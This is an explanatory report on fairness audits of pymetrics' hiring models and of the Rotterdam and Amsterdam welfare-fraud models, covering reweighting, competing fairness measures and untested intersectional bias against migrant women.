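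The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But when the researchers limited the simulation to jobs like those each person had applied for, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The paper gives these rates for all applicants together, so it isn't known whether Black women were rejected for every job more often than other people.

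### Missing race data and unmeasured ability

About 60% of applicants had no race on record. Some employers didn't allow pymetrics to ask, so this is consistent with the 75% survey response rate the company reported in 2020. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact because they had to exclude affected applicants who hadn't reported their race, and positions where too few applicants had. They surely undercounted the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if employers that allowed the question differed from those that didn't.

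The study also applies an American legal standard, the four-fifths rule, to applicants from all over the world. Of those whose country is known, only about 35% were in the United States. Results that fail the rule for a job in London are still informative, but they have no direct legal meaning there.

The records don't show how good the applicants were. If the people a model turned down would have done badly in the job, an American employer could defend the model in court as job-related, though the employer might still lose if a less discriminatory method would work equally well. Adverse impact is enough to start an investigation but not to settle it. The 2020 audit doesn't help here because it never tested the games. The one model the auditors examined in detail had an AUROC of 0.72, so it was moderately good at distinguishing the client's successful employees from other players, but that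 doesn't show it could predict which applicants would succeed.

Bana, who co-wrote the study, told HR Dive that an employer could check the model's mistakes by letting a random sample of applicants past the first stage, whatever the model recommended, and seeing how they did. Employers could then compare the model's mistakes about Black women with its mistakes about everyone else, instead of comparing selection rates alone.

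### The company's defence

pymetrics' *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a white paper for potential customers, says that the company complies with the four-fifths rule for "all gender and ethnic groups". The combined figures support this, but the figures for individual positions don't. The white paper also mentions the Northeastern audit and promises frequent checks on models in use, because a different pool of applicants can change the results. The company therefore knew about the most likely cause of the failures.

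The best argument for pymetrics is that the alternatives are worse. According to the white paper, recruiters who read résumés select 74 applicants of colour for every 100 white applicants, and traditional tests of mental ability select only 32. In the 2026 study, the average ratio for Black applicants across positions was 0.84. If the figures were comparable, an employer that went back from pymetrics to reading résumés would probably put Black applicants at a greater disadvantage.

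The figure of 74 isn't really comparable with pymetrics' ratio. It seems to come from the white paper's estimate that white applicants get 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, since 100 divided by 136 is 0.74. That estimate combines many résumé studies, which typically compare applicants with equivalent qualifications, while pymetrics' ratio comes from real applicants, who may differ in many ways. To find out whether résumé screening or pymetrics is fairer, an employer would have to use both on the same people.

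Bana told HR Dive that the results surprised her, because she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked for comment on the study.

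## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

In 2023, Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that chose which welfare applications to investigate, on live applications and abandoned it the same year after finding signs of bias. Employers, by contrast, used pymetrics' models for years before anyone published results for individual positions. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that independent evaluations of the welfare and employment systems governments use are fairly rare. Amsterdam and Rotterdam are exceptions because both cities gave journalists access to their models.

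### Rotterdam's earlier model

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients, and from 2017 to 2021 it used a model to help choose which of them to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The model gave each person a score from 0 to 1 based on 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The city investigated around 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some investigations involved home visits, in which officials reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

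Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent nearly two years trying to obtain the system. The city handed over the source code and the model but refused to release the training data, citing privacy. It sent charts of the data instead, but the file behind the charts contained the records of roughly 12,700 people, without their names. The city confirmed that this was a mistake.

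The journalists used the model and the records to run a counterfactual audit. They made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and counted how many people in each copy scored above the cut-off for the riskiest tenth. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above it, although their average score was only about 0.02 higher. In similar tests, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to score above the cut-off as people with good Dutch. Parents also scored higher, partly because of factors linked to parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

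Women with children had the highest average score of the four combinations of gender and parenthood. But being a woman added 0.022 to the score of someone without children and 0.018 to the score of a parent, so the interaction very slightly favoured mothers.

The journalists also compared a migrant mother with a single Dutch man, changing many inputs at once. When they gave the people in the data the migrant mother's characteristics, more than 26% scored above the cut-off, over five times the share with the opposite characteristics. Separate penalties for these characteristics could explain the gap. In another test, mothers with money problems were almost three times as likely to be flagged as men with the opposite characteristics. Multiplying that by the 2.22 factor for poor Dutch language skills gives more than six. The calculation is rough because the tests had different starting points,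 but it shows no sign of an extra penalty for migrant mothers.

Rotterdam didn't release the results of its investigations, so Lighthouse couldn't tell how often the model flagged innocent people in each group. Some groups may have broken the rules more often. But by the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. It also gave young people higher scores on very little evidence, since only 52 people in the training data were under 27.

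The code included a script to check, one characteristic at a time, whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city confirmed it had never used the script, but said it suspended the model because other internal checks had found bias it couldn't remove.

### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers screened every application for benefits and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of them. The city hoped Smart Check would lead to fewer investigations, a higher share of them finding real errors, and less bias than the caseworkers showed, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

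The model had 15 inputs, among them an applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that makes it easier for staff to see why an application received a high score. Smart Check sent any application with a score above 0.56 for further investigation.

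The weakest part of the design was the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had decided what counted as a serious error partly by judgement, so the model could learn their biases. The data also differed from the applications the model would screen. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people.

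The city's fairness goal was for the model to wrongly flag the same share of every group. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for the city's own developers, calls this measure group-size adjusted false positives. Unlike the false-positive rate, it divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including people whose applications do need investigating. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 80 of 100 in another have made no errors, and the model wrongly flags eight people in each. The share is 8% in both groups, so the model is fair by the city's measure. But an applicant with a correct form has a 20% chance of being flagged in the first group and 10% in the second.

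The city chose its measure because a needless investigation can be very stressful, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. The measure is also practical because the city can calculate it without knowing how many faulty applications the model missed.

### The first test

In 2022 the city ran the model on nearly a year of recent applications, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women. Lighthouse Reports analysed the original model and found that people without Dutch nationality were also at a disadvantage on most measures.

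| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not be flagged (false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as badly as Dutch applicants by the city's measure, and 1.7 times as badly by the false-positive rate. The last row shows the opposite disparity, because a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The first section describes this conflict between fairness measures.

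The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The original model had the opposite biases, so adopting it would have replaced one set of biases with another.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias against migrants, the city used *reweighting*, which makes some training records count for more than others. The standard formula is

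weight = number of records expected if group and label were unrelated ÷ actual number of records

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula in terms of probabilities. Suppose the training data contain 100 past investigations of people with non-Western nationality and 100 of people with Western nationality, and investigators found serious errors in 60 of the first group and 40 of the second. Half of the records have serious errors, so the expected number under the formula is 50 in each group.

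| Records | Actual | Expected | Weight | Total after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, errors | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no errors | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, errors | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no errors | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps to predict errors, so inputs that correlate with nationality are less useful to the model.

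The correction works only for the groups the developer chooses. Suppose the 100 non-Western records cover 50 women and 50 men, and 35 of the women's records and 25 of the men's have errors. With the weights from the table, the error rate falls from 70% to 61% for non-Western women and from 50% to 40% for non-Western men. The combined rate is 50%, so the data look balanced by nationality, but the model can still learn that non-Western women are a high risk.

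The developer could calculate separate weights for each combination of gender and nationality. But adding parenthood and three age bands would make 24 subgroups with two labels each, so 3,400 records would average about 70 per weight.

Amsterdam reweighted the training data by nationality alone. Afterwards, Smart Check wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the public Algorithm Register, the city said that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

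Full-time parents already had a higher false-positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap as a side effect. The city later said that its bias analysis hadn't covered whether applicants had children.

Reweighting can also shift errors from one group to another. Ionescu and colleagues tested it on 3,000 simulated datasets in which a model had to find people with a condition. When the condition was more common in a minority group, reweighting raised the share of that group's cases the model missed by six percentage points. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from this deterioration, a form of levelling down. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The labels in those simulations were correct. If Amsterdam's labels were biased because investigators had been too quick to find fault with migrants, the same adjustment could have made the model's judgements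 of migrants more accurate.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in 2023. (The City of Amsterdam says the pilot ran from April to August, while Lighthouse says June to August.) The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often.

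Accounts differ on whether Smart Check worked better than the caseworkers. The city's summary says that it appeared to work better, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at picking out applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse's account is better supported because it uses counts of correct and incorrect flags that the city supplied, while the city's summary gives no figures.

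It is also unclear how well anyone could compare the model with the caseworkers. The joint investigation says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse's methodology says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The two accounts may differ because, according to the register, an employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation began. That check would catch some wrong flags but wouldn't show whom the caseworkers would have flagged without the model.

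The model probably led to too many investigations because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications, since it had learned from data in which more than half of the cases had serious errors. The city could have raised the cut-off. It is harder to explain why the bias reversed. Reweighting may have overcorrected for a population unlike the training data, or the applicants may have changed since the first test. As with pymetrics, a good result before release didn't carry over to real use.

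Some of the reversal may also have been chance. Lighthouse gives no margin of error for the 22% gap, and 1,600 applications is a small sample for measuring it. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the 22% gap would come from a difference of 18 people. A gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in six even if the model treated women and men alike. With these group sizes, the gap would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about a fifth of all applicants.

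In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, and the council agreed in April 2024. According to Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. At the pilot's pace, that would have added roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications, probably enough to show whether a gap of this size between women and men was real. It would also have led to several hundred more needless investigations if the model had kept making mistakes at the rate in the example.

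### Nobody published a result for migrant women

The city's handbook warns about intersectional bias and says that developers can define groups by a combination of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials about this problem in Smart Check. He said that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but leave the model discriminating against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

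Neither the city's published accounts nor Lighthouse Reports' analysis includes a test of any such combination. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city and Lighthouse agreed on a cooperative audit, which Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. The journalists sent code to the city, officials ran it on the real data, and the journalists received only totals. These covered eight comparisons based on gender, age, nationality and parenthood, each taken separately. In Rotterdam, the journalists could test any combination because a mistake by that city had given them individual records.

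The separate totals for gender and nationality can't show how Smart Check treated migrant women. The table shows two invented sets of results for a pilot with 400 people in each group. In both, the model wrongly flags 12% of women, 10% of men, 12% of Dutch applicants and 10% of non-Dutch applicants.

| Group | Wrongly flagged if the separate effects add up | Wrongly flagged with a strong interaction |
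|---|---|---|
| Dutch women | 13% | 8% |
| Dutch men | 11% | 16% |
| Non-Dutch women | 11% | 16% |
| Non-Dutch men | 9% | 4% |

In the last column, the model wrongly flags non-Dutch women four times as often as non-Dutch men, yet anyone who looked only at nationality would conclude that it favoured migrants. There is no evidence that Amsterdam's model had this pattern of errors, but the city could have checked because it had recorded both gender and nationality.

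With 400 people in a group, a rate of 16% has a margin of error of less than four percentage points. The pilot was therefore large enough to detect a difference as big as the one in the last column, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Measuring the interaction would have been harder still, because the estimate combines the random errors of all four groups.

### Whether to build such a model at all

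De Koning and others on the team thought the pilot had served its purpose. The city had consulted experts, tested for bias twice and limited the trial, and it stopped when the results were poor. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its model for about four years. Stopping also cost little compared with a scandal like the one over Dutch childcare benefits, in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

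The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, opposed the experiment. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022, before the first test, the council advised them to stop. It argued that the model infringed applicants' fundamental rights and that processing everyone's personal data this way was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the pilot would have included about 48 fraudulent applications. The developers removed some inputs the council had criticised, including age, but continued the project.

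The pilot's results can't settle this disagreement. Even if Smart Check had flagged every group equally, the council could still have objected to using personal data on thousands of honest applicants to find a small number of dishonest ones. De Zwart also questioned whether a city should judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied.

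The council was right that the project might end in discrimination, and the city could have saved its money by listening. But a fairness test can't determine whether a policy is justified, so politicians would have had to decide that even if the results had been better. *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article on Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, describes a report that Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at the university, wrote for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Weerts found that fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but not whether there is a good reason for it. Weerts still thinks fraud-detection algorithms could be acceptable in some cases, although the expense might make it more sensible to prevent fraud in other ways.

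The best argument against refusing to build the model is that the caseworkers were biased too, and the city measured their bias only because it needed a benchmark for Smart Check. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, points out that stopping it was a decision to go back to the caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, one of the longest-serving members of the Participation Council, said its members had always considered the old process discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025. The published comparisons of caseworkers' mistakes also treat gender and nationality separately, so nobody outside the city can tell whether migrant women are better off without Smart Check.
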